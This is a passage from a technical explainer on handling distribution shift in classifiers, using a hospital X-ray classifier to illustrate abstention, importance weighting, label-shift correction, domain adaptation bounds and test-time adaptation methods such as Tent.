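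A hospital could use PQ learning to sort individual scans after installing a classifier, while TDS learning is more like deciding whether to install it at all. Rejecting everything is wasteful if only the children's scans are unfamiliar. TDS learning's second condition is also weak, since an algorithm may meet it and still reject a hospital whose patients differ only slightly from those in the training data. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, developed a version that must accept whenever the two input distributions are close.

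The same work gives faster PQ algorithms for convenient training distributions and a bound for when no classifier is perfect. The bound includes training error divided by the permitted rejection rate, so it weakens quickly when the data are imperfect. Suppose the best classifier on the training data and the best compromise between the two hospitals each have a training error of 0.5%, and the system may reject 5% of training inputs. This term alone is then (0.005 + 0.005) / 0.05 = 20%.

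Without any assumption about the training distribution, rejecting whole datasets is no easier than rejecting individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed how to turn any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner. When a TDS learner rejects, it has found some difference between the training and test samples. The procedure amplifies that difference until it can divide the input space into regions where the PQ learner answers and regions where it declines. TDS learning is therefore probably intractable in this setting even for halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary.

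These results mostly concern classifiers much simpler than a modern image network. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended TDS learning to some neural networks that predict numbers, but no comparable guarantee covers the chest X-ray classifier, so the hospital has to rely on detection scores and tests.

### Mistakes against abstentions

Deployed systems often receive inputs one at a time. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied a stream of T inputs, any number of which an adversary may have inserted among the ordinary ones. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but abstaining is penalized only on ordinary inputs, where it counts as a false abstention.

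Their result covers an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance and a learner that does not know the distribution of ordinary inputs. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, the learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and expected false abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α). In the worst case, no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. For a million inputs and d = 1, ignoring constants, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 of each, while α = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 false abstentions.

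Knowing the ordinary distribution helps a lot. Over the same million inputs, the learner then makes at most 48 mistakes and an expected two false abstentions, even against an adversary that reacts to its decisions. This is a good reason to record carefully what normal data look like. However, the learner sees the correct label at least after each answer, and a hospital often would not.

### Where flagging falls short

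Confidence becomes less reliable under shift, which is when a detector most depends on it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data, worked well under mild corruption, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew significantly as the corruption got worse. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks worked best under heavy corruption, and five networks provided most of the benefit. In a separate test with digit classifiers, most methods gave high confidence on images of letters. The networks are old, so the sizes of these effects may differ in newer ones, but tuning confidence on familiar data still does not ensure that it is right on unfamiliar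 data.

The same problem affects language models that answer only above a confidence threshold. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, note that existing guarantees on selective risk assume a fixed distribution. Their method adjusts the threshold after each thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a user marks an answer as wrong, every lower threshold would also have let it through, so one rating gives information about many thresholds. The number of wrong answers beyond the target then grows only with the square root of the number of questions. Adjusting the threshold is already a modest kind of adaptation, and it depends on user feedback.

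False alarms are another problem, because unknown-class inputs are usually rare. In the experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 24.2% of CIFAR-10 images when its threshold caught 95% of the house numbers. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 images were unknown, the detector would catch 95 of them but also flag about 2,400 familiar images, so fewer than one flag in 25 would be correct. With the abstain class, which flagged 1.9% of familiar images, about one flag in three would be correct. An AUROC of 95.5% does not reflect this problem, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the unknown class is.

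Operators tend to ignore alarms that are frequently false. This is known as alarm fatigue, and it can undo much of the benefit of a sensitive detector. A new scanner makes alarm fatigue worse because it causes the detector to flag more readable scans.

Some decisions also cannot wait for a person. In Chow's rule, delay adds to the cost of a referral, c_r. Once c_r reaches the cost of an error, c_e, the system should never abstain. A car that fails to recognise a traffic sign at speed needs an automatic fallback, and braking has its own risks. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that can stop partway through a task, such as a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard.

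Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess it, and how they fix the cause. The fix depends on why the input was unfamiliar. If a car designed for European roads encounters a Chinese traffic sign, it is outside the conditions it was designed for, and the sensible response may be to keep it out of China. A rare European sign is within those conditions, so the car needs better training data.

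Referrals can also affect some groups of people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning when a face classifier performs badly on dark-skinned people because its training data contained too few of them. The classifier would make fewer mistakes by refusing to classify these people, but that refusal is also harmful. Collecting more representative data is better, even if it costs more.

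Finally, flagging inputs does not improve the network's performance on the new task. If a frozen network refers 30% of the new scanner's scans to radiologists in the first month, it will still refer about 30% a year later, and the hospital will still be paying for those readings. But each reading also provides a label, which the hospital could use to adapt the classifier.

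## Correcting predictions when the kind of shift is known

If a hospital knows what kind of shift it faces, it can often correct a classifier's predictions without any new labels. The corrections take little compute, and some need only arithmetic on the classifier's outputs. But each correction assumes that some part of the data distribution stayed the same, and correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make the predictions worse.

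### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the new hospital has different scans but the same p(y|x). The hospital wants a low average loss under p*, but its labels come from p0. Multiplying and dividing by p0(x) connects the two distributions:

E*[loss] = Σ p*(x) p(y|x) loss(x,y)

= Σ p0(x) p(y|x) × [p*(x)/p0(x)] × loss(x,y)

= E0[w(x) × loss(x,y)], where w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x)

If each training scan's loss is multiplied by w(x), the average over those scans estimates the loss at the new hospital. Engineers can use this weighted average to evaluate a classifier, or train a new one to minimise it.

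Suppose 90% of the training scans come from adults and 10% from children, while the new hospital treats equal numbers of each. An adult's scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a child's gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of adults and 20% of children, its error at the training hospital is 6.5%. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 12.5%, which is correct for the new hospital if its adults and children each resemble those in the training data.

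The estimate gets noisier as the groups diverge, because a few heavily weighted scans dominate the average. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 10,000 training scans and a new hospital that is half children:

| Children in training data | Weight of a child's scan | Weight of an adult's scan | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 3,600 |
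| 1% | 50 | 0.51 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.50 | 40 |

In the last row, ten children's scans carry half the total weight. If the training data contained no children, p0(x) would be zero for their scans and no weighting could make up for the missing data. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound on how far a weighted classifier falls short of the best one. The bound grows with the Rényi divergence between the hospitals' data. One version of that divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight, and a larger average squared weight also means a smaller effective sample size.

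Images do not fall into two groups, so engineers have to estimate the weights. They can train a second classifier to distinguish the hospitals, using equal numbers of scans from each. If it gives a training scan a probability d of coming from the new hospital, the weight is d/(1 − d), so d = 0.8 gives a weight of 4. This works badly when the hospitals are easy to tell apart. For example, the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source hospital would give almost every training scan a weight near zero. Weighting by age group alone avoids this problem but does not correct for differences between scanners.

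Weights can also be used to set a safety margin without retraining. In *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) study planners who must choose a plan before they know its costs. Their method puts a range around each cost forecast and widens it until it covers, say, 90% of the held-out past cases, counting each case by its weight. If the weights are exactly right, coverage under the new distribution differs from 90% by at most the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, divided by n + 1 for n held-out cases. If the largest weight is 5, the smallest is 0.56 and there are 999 held-out cases, the difference is at most 0.9 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker when the weights are estimated.

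### Why the weights fade in large networks

Weighting matters most for a model that cannot fit all of its training data, such as the straight line fitted to y = x² above, because the weights determine where it is wrong. A large network can usually classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade errors on adults against errors on children.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. For each of 17 weightings, the label for a test image was decided by majority vote over nine training runs. On average, 82%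 of the weightings gave an image the same label. Individual runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model used to identify whether two sentences meant the same thing.

The usual training loss helps explain the result. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying it by w gives

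w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 5 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 5, or about 1.6. That is a lot when margins are around 2, but very little once training has pushed them to 100. Even a weight of 256 only takes off 5.5. For linear networks and data that a flat boundary can separate, earlier theory had shown that training approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a more general account of why the influence of the weights declines.

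Stopping training early preserves some of the effect of the importance weights, as does L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using L2 regularisation this way, because the effect of the importance weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the difference between the two distributions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists several alternatives.

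Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift, but the argument about margins also applies to weights that depend on the input. It does not apply when the weights are used to measure a trained classifier's error on held-out scans. For large networks, importance weighting is therefore probably more dependable for estimating performance than for improving it.

### Correcting for label shift

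Label shift allows a correction that leaves the network alone. If each disease looks the same as before and only the disease rates have changed, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each diagnosis:

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) × [p*(y)/p0(y)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The hospital knows everything on the right except p*(y), the new disease rates.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate those rates from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true class. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90% of pneumonia cases, and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly calls 10% of other scans positive. Pneumonia prevalence in the training data was 10%. At the new hospital the classifier calls 34% of scans positive. If the new prevalence is π, then

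0.34 = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.30. Pneumonia is now 0.30/0.10 = 3 times as common as in training, and its absence is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 times as common. A score of 0.50 becomes

(3 × 0.50) / (3 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.50) ≈ 0.79

and any scan that originally scored above about 0.21 now more likely than not shows pneumonia.

The method needs three conditions:

- the change is a label shift;
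- every class at the new hospital appears in the training data, which excludes a new disease;
- the confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the classifier calls sick and healthy patients positive at different rates.

The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, an error of one percentage point in the share of scans classified as positive shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. With rates of 55% and 45%, the same error shifts it by 10 points. The equation can also produce impossible values. With the first pair of rates, if the classifier labeled 8% of scans positive, the estimated prevalence would be −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero, although a clearly negative value from a large sample is also evidence that the first condition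 is false.

They then retrain the classifier with the estimated class weights, which is open to Byrd and Lipton's objection. Rescaling the classifier's outputs instead of retraining avoids this objection.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had already proposed a method that uses the scores themselves instead of only the final answers:

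1. Start with the training prevalence.
2. Rescale every new scan's score to the current prevalence.
3. Take the average of the rescaled scores as the new prevalence, and return to step 2 until it stops changing.

Suppose the classifier gives just two scores. At the training hospital, 9% of all scans are true positives and 9% are false positives, so the calibrated score is 0.50 for a positive call and about 0.012 for a negative one. If 34% of calls are positive, successive estimates of the prevalence rise from 10% to 17.8%, 24.0%, 27.4% and 28.9%, and settle at 30%. This matches the confusion-matrix estimate because the scores are perfectly calibrated.

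Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class, then applied them to test sets in which one class made up 20% of cases. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Iterative method | Confusion matrix | Using the true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
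| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

These gains are large for so little work, at least on two of the datasets. However, the experimenters created the shift by leaving out cases from one class, which guaranteed that it was label shift.

The iterative method needs reasonably accurate probabilities, which modern networks often don't provide. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that, with a suitable recalibration step, the iterative method outperformed confusion-matrix methods across a range of datasets. It also proved that the quantity the method maximises is concave, which removes an earlier worry that the method might get stuck at a merely local maximum.

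Correction also changes which scans a hospital should refer. After correction, the most uncertain scan is the one that originally scored 0.21, rather than the one that scored 0.50. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) applied the iterative method before deciding where to abstain and found that it tended to improve several abstention rules. It did not reliably help a rule with thresholds tuned on held-out data, since those thresholds may not suit the new disease rates.

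### The same 34% with a different cause

An epidemic is only one reason the classifier might call 34% of scans positive. If prevalence is still 10% but a new scanner makes some healthy lungs look hazy, raising the false-positive rate to 27.8%, the share of positive calls is also 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.278 × 0.90 ≈ 34%. A third possible reason is covariate shift, where the hospital sees more patients with suspicious-looking scans but the probability of disease for a scan with a given appearance is unchanged.

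| | Epidemic (label shift) | Different patients (covariate shift) | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 17.8% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95.5% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20.7% | 27.8% |
| Positive calls | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Right probability for a score of 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

With the new scanner, the label-shift correction moves the score in the wrong direction. Suppose the hospital starts antibiotics immediately when the probability exceeds 0.75 and sends less certain cases to a radiologist. The classifier calls 340 of every 1,000 patients positive. A radiologist would examine all 340 if their scores were left uncorrected, but the correction raises the scores above 0.75, so all 340 get antibiotics immediately, including 250 who do not have pneumonia.

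In one experiment by Saerens and colleagues, adjusting the outputs slightly lowered accuracy when the class frequencies had not changed. They and Lipton and colleagues recommend testing for a shift first, to avoid correcting when nothing has changed. But such a test would detect a change in all three columns of the table, so it cannot determine which correction to use. Lipton and colleagues also call their method one of the first things to try even where label shift does not hold, which seems too generous given its results here.

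Unlabelled scans can sometimes rule out label shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training scans to match the estimated disease rates, then checking whether their features match those of the new scans. Images from a scanner that added an unfamiliar texture would fail this check.

Even a perfect version of this check would miss some failures. Suppose the new scanner makes two in nine healthy scans look exactly like typical pneumonia scans. These healthy scans make up 20% of all scans, and real cases another 10%. The images then have exactly the same distribution as in an epidemic with 30% prevalence, and the false-positive rate is 27.8%, as in the table. No analysis of unlabelled scans can distinguish the two situations, however many scans there are.

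Knowledge from outside the data can help identify the kind of shift. Lipton and colleagues favour label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. The hospital would also know if it had just bought a scanner. A few labels would help even more. If a radiologist read 20 randomly chosen scans flagged as positive, about 16 would show pneumonia in the epidemic and about five with the faulty scanner.

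### A bound on error at the new hospital

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how bad a classifier's error can be after a shift when nobody knows its kind. For two classes, and leaving aside sampling error, any classifier h in a model class H satisfies

error*(h) ≤ error0(h) + ½ d(p0, p*) + λ

**Source error**, error0(h), is the classifier's error at the training hospital. Labelled training-hospital scans can measure it.

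**Divergence**, d(p0, p*), measures how much the two hospitals' inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. For any two classifiers in H, the rate at which they disagree may differ between the hospitals, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. Unlabelled scans are enough to estimate d, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of scans grows. In practice, engineers approximate d by training a classifier to tell the hospitals apart, as with importance weights.

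**The error of the best joint model**, λ, is the smallest value of error0(g) + error*(g) for any single classifier g in H. It is large when no classifier in H works well at both hospitals. If a new diagnostic standard changed the correct label for 30% of scans without changing the images, λ would be at least 30%. Measuring λ requires labels from the new hospital.

The proof compares h with the best joint model g. At the new hospital, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½ d higher than at the training hospital, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound.

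The pneumonia example shows how loose the bound can be. Let H contain four rules: follow the classifier's call, reverse it, always say pneumonia, or never say it. Following the call has a source error of 10%. Positive calls rose from 18% to 34%, so the divergence term is 16%. In both the epidemic and the new-scanner case, λ is 20%, and the three terms add up to a bound of 46%. The actual target error is 10% in the epidemic and 26% with the new scanner.

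*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same components across bounds of this type and stresses that eliminating the divergence may not be enough. Many methods train a network to produce similar features for both hospitals, which reduces the divergence but may increase λ. Suppose the features match perfectly and the classifier makes no errors at the training hospital, where prevalence is 10%. It must then call 10% of scans positive at the new hospital too, so if prevalence there is 30%, it gets at least 20% of scans wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general result of this kind and calls the approach fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that learning such features can introduce an error that nobody can observe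 without labels.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, an algorithm cannot avoid the terms in the bound by making better use of the unlabelled scans. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. Covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough to guarantee a low error. For any algorithm that has no labels from the new distribution, however much data it has, there is a case satisfying both assumptions in which its error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

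One of their examples places the training inputs at odd-numbered points on a line and the new inputs at even-numbered points. The classifiers are thresholds, which give one label below some value and the other label above it. The points are so close together that thresholds barely distinguish the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. Every training point has the label 0. The new points could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds either way because no point appears in both sets. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it must do badly in at least one of them.

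Another pair of examples shows that importance weighting can either eliminate error or cause it. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere. The new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The available classifiers predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training chooses a threshold of 0.7, which is wrong on only 10% of the training data, and so predicts 0 for every new input. Weighting uses only the training examples above 0.9 and so predicts 1 for every new input. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the new labels are all 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but interleaving the points as in the previous example restores it.

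These are worst cases, and they do not show that adaptation usually fails. Ben-David and Luu's group say that it works in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee based only on covariate shift plus one of the other two conditions. If the divergence and λ are both small, ordinary training on the old data is enough, and assuming covariate shift adds nothing to the guarantee. Stronger assumptions can also support a guarantee. For example, under the three conditions for label shift, the estimated disease rates converge to the true ones as the samples grow.

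Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under strong, favourable assumptions, the total number of examples needed for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. That is discouraging for images, which have a vast number of possible inputs. But most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, and in some settings these provably reduce the number of labelled examples needed to the usual level.

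Labels from the new hospital reduce the problem more directly. Ben-David and Blitzer's group analysed training on a weighted average of the two hospitals' errors, with weight α on the new hospital and 1 − α on the old one. This average differs from the new hospital's error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). In the pneumonia example, that limit is 18 percentage points for α = 0.5 and 3.6 points for α = 0.9. A higher α puts more weight on the few new labels, which makes the result noisier, so the best choice depends on how many labels there are and how different the hospitals look.

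Abstention also allows guarantees under arbitrary shift, both for PQ learning and for the agents Goel and colleagues studied. The impossibility theorems still apply to a network that must give an answer for every input and updates itself on unlabelled inputs without an explicit model of the shift.

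## Updating a network on unlabelled inputs

A network can also adapt to an unknown kind of shift by updating on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. This often recovers much of the accuracy lost to noise, blur and similar corruptions. But the impossibility theorems show that it isn't guaranteed to work in general, and it sometimes makes a network worse.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled old data and unlabelled new data together and then freezes it. In test-time adaptation, the receiving hospital has the trained network but none of the original scans, and the network keeps changing during use. The survey covers only covariate shift, as do most of the experiments below.

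Without labels, a method needs another signal to update the network. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the signal they use and the part of the model they change. The simplest method only recomputes some averages inside the network. Tent updates the network to make its predictions more confident, and test-time training trains the network on an extra task that needs no human labels.

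### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing between layers within a stable range. For each feature x, such a layer computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ² from each batch of images. Engineers then normally fix both at their training averages. Re-estimation calculates them afresh in use:

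1. Collect a batch of unlabelled scans.
2. At each normalisation layer, replace the training values of μ and σ² with those of the batch.
3. Classify the batch. Every learned parameter stays the same.

Consider a classifier with one feature that averages −2 for normal scans and +2 for pneumonia scans, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The training data contain equal numbers of each, so μ is 0 and σ is about 2.06. The classifier predicts pneumonia whenever x̂ is positive. A new scanner then adds 3 to every value, which moves the class averages to 1 and 5. If the values within each class follow a bell curve, these are the results:

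| Statistics from | μ | σ | x̂, average normal scan | x̂, average pneumonia scan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 2.43 | 98% of normal scans |
| Batch, 50% pneumonia | 3 | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.97 | Almost none |
| Batch, 90% pneumonia | 4.6 | 1.30 | −2.77 | 0.31 | 21% of pneumonia scans |
| Batch, all pneumonia | 5 | 0.50 | none in batch | 0 | 50% of pneumonia scans |

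Recentring removes whatever the scans in a batch have in common. In a mixed batch, that is the constant the scanner adds, but in a batch of pneumonia patients, recentring also removes the signs of pneumonia. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about inputs that arrive in long runs of one class, where even a large batch gives statistics that describe the class instead of the shift.

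Re-estimation therefore assumes that the mix of classes has stayed roughly the same. The mean alone is not enough to check this, just as the share of positive calls was not enough to tell a new scanner from an epidemic.

Two groups tested the idea on corrupted images at about the same time. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, averaged over all corruptions and severities, when it could use every image with the same corruption. With batches of only eight images, it reached 48.6%. Small batches give noisy estimates, so they blended the old and new statistics:

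μ = N/(N + n) × μ_training + n/(N + n) × μ_batch

where n is the batch size and N sets how much the training value counts. With N = 16 and n = 8, the new scanner's mean of 3 would have a weight of one third, and the layer would use μ = 1. Blending is safer when a batch might contain only one class, but it also leaves more of the scanner's effect in place.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that batches of about 100 images were enough and larger ones helped only slightly. Reusing the first batch's statistics for all later batches worked almost as well. That would suit a hospital with one new scanner, because a patient's result would no longer depend on which other patients were in the batch.

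The method lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a set of ordinary photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Nado and colleagues explain that the training statistics still described these images accurately, so replacing them with estimates from a small batch only added noise.

### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step to re-estimation. Their loss is the average entropy of the network's predictions on a batch of B inputs:

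L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p_ic ln p_ic

where p_ic is the probability that the network gives to class c for input i. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. Re-estimate μ and σ² at every normalisation layer.
2. Predict a class for each input and calculate L.
3. Find how L would change with each γ and β, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers L.
4. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

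The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and everything else stays frozen. Wang and colleagues restricted the update because the parameters are the network's only remaining record of the training data. In their tests on corrupted images, updating all of the parameters never improved on the original network. However, the best choice of parameters to update may depend on the shift. On a harder task, where a network trained on computer-generated objects was tested on real ones, Tent reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating everything except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%.

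Tent needs a batch because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by giving the top class a probability of 1. Sharing γ and β across many inputs makes that harder. Engineers can also create a batch from one input. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a method that makes slightly altered copies of a CT scan, keeps those whose predictions have low entropy, updates γ and β on them, and restores the original values before the next scan.

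### One step on four scans

The loss contains no labels, so the update cannot depend on which predictions are right. Suppose a two-class network computes a score z = γx̂ + β and turns it into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). It starts with γ = 1 and β = 0 and receives four scans with x̂ equal to −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.

The slope of a scan's entropy with respect to γ is −x̂ z p(1 − p), which averages −0.16 over the batch. With a step size of 2, which is far larger than normal to make the change visible, γ rises to 1.32. β stays at 0 because the batch is symmetrical.

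| Scan | x̂ | Correct diagnosis | Prediction | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.4 | Normal | Right | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B | −0.2 | Pneumonia | Wrong | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.2 | Pneumonia | Right | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| D | 1.4 | Normal | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Average entropy falls from 0.59 to 0.54, but accuracy stays at 50%. Confidence in the wrong diagnosis for D rises exactly as much as confidence in the right one for A.

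*ZeroSiam* (2025) observes that minimising entropy raises the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the true class. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out that, with two classes, p and 1 − p have the same entropy, so two networks can give opposite answers with equal confidence and have the same loss. *CAMA* (2026) proves that an entropy step taken directly on an input's logits widens the top class's lead over every other class, which means that such a step cannot correct a wrong prediction.

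Tent can correct mistakes because all inputs share the parameters it updates. Suppose that, after a shift, three normal scans score −0.9, −0.5 and 0.1, and three pneumonia scans score 4, 4.4 and 5. The network misreads only the normal scan at 0.1. That scan pulls β upwards with a strength of 0.02. The pneumonia scans add only 0.16 between them, because the network is already confident about them and their entropy can't fall much further. The other two normal scans pull β downwards with a combined strength of 0.30, so β falls, and after enough steps the misread scan's score drops below zero.

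More generally, entropy is highest at the boundary between classes, so reducing it tends to move the boundary out of crowded regions and into gaps. This helps if each class forms its own cluster and most of the cluster starts on the correct side. But if the three normal scans had scores of −0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the same update would change the one correct prediction to pneumonia. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which includes experiments on medical images, traces the method's failures to clusters that merge under the shift. Minimising entropy then compresses the merged group further, and the network can collapse, giving nearly every input the same label.

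### When entropy is a useful signal

The case for entropy began when Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. They also found that more severe corruption raised both entropy and error. This is largely because training on labelled data taught the network to give confident answers when an image has features typical of its class, and many of those features survive moderate noise.

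But lowering entropy is only loosely linked to lowering error. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22. Entropy and loss both fell in most combinations, but the size of the fall in entropy only weakly predicted how much the predictions improved.

It is also unclear whether the method works because of confident, correct predictions. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, ran Tent on noisy ImageNet images after removing every image that the network initially classified correctly. The removed images made up 45% of the set and had much lower entropy than average. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when Tent used all the images. When they removed every image whose correct label was among the network's top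 ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.88 points.

Press and colleagues explain the gains through the network's internal features. Minimising entropy pulls the features of similar images together. At first these clusters stay close to the training averages for their classes, and accuracy rises. With many more steps the clusters keep tightening but drift away from those averages, and accuracy falls. This account fits the example with six scans, in which a misclassified input can benefit from its neighbours. It also means that low entropy cannot be used to decide when to stop, because entropy falls in both phases.

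Entropy is less useful when the original network's confidence was never closely tied to the labels. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained with labels against three trained without them. The self-supervised networks classified an image by comparing its features with the average features of each class. At the same entropy, they tended to have a higher true loss. On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the error of a label-trained network from 55.8% to 51.0%. It barely helped the three self-supervised networks, whose errors went from 69.2% to 67.3%, from 68.0% to 67.5%, and from 76.5% to 76.6%. These networks were also less accurate to begin with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training without labels.

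A large shift can also break the link between confidence and accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. If an input belongs to a class the network wasn't trained on, any increase in confidence is confidence in a wrong answer.

### Training on an auxiliary task

Test-time training learns from a task whose answers a computer can generate. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The main task and the rotation task share the network's early layers, and each then has its own branch.

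1. Before deployment, train the whole network on labelled images, minimising the sum of the classification loss and the rotation loss.
2. When a test image arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotate them, and take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss. This changes the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the updated shared layers and the original classification branch.
4. Discard the update before the next image. An online version keeps it and takes only one step per image.

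Unlike Tent, test-time training works on a single image and updates the network before classifying the image. Its main disadvantage is that it changes the original training, so a hospital could not apply it to a classifier bought without a rotation branch.

Getting better at rotation need not make the network better at diagnosis. Write g_m for the gradient of the main classification loss with respect to the shared parameters, and g_s for the gradient of the auxiliary loss. A small step of size η against g_s changes the main loss by approximately

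−η (g_m · g_s)

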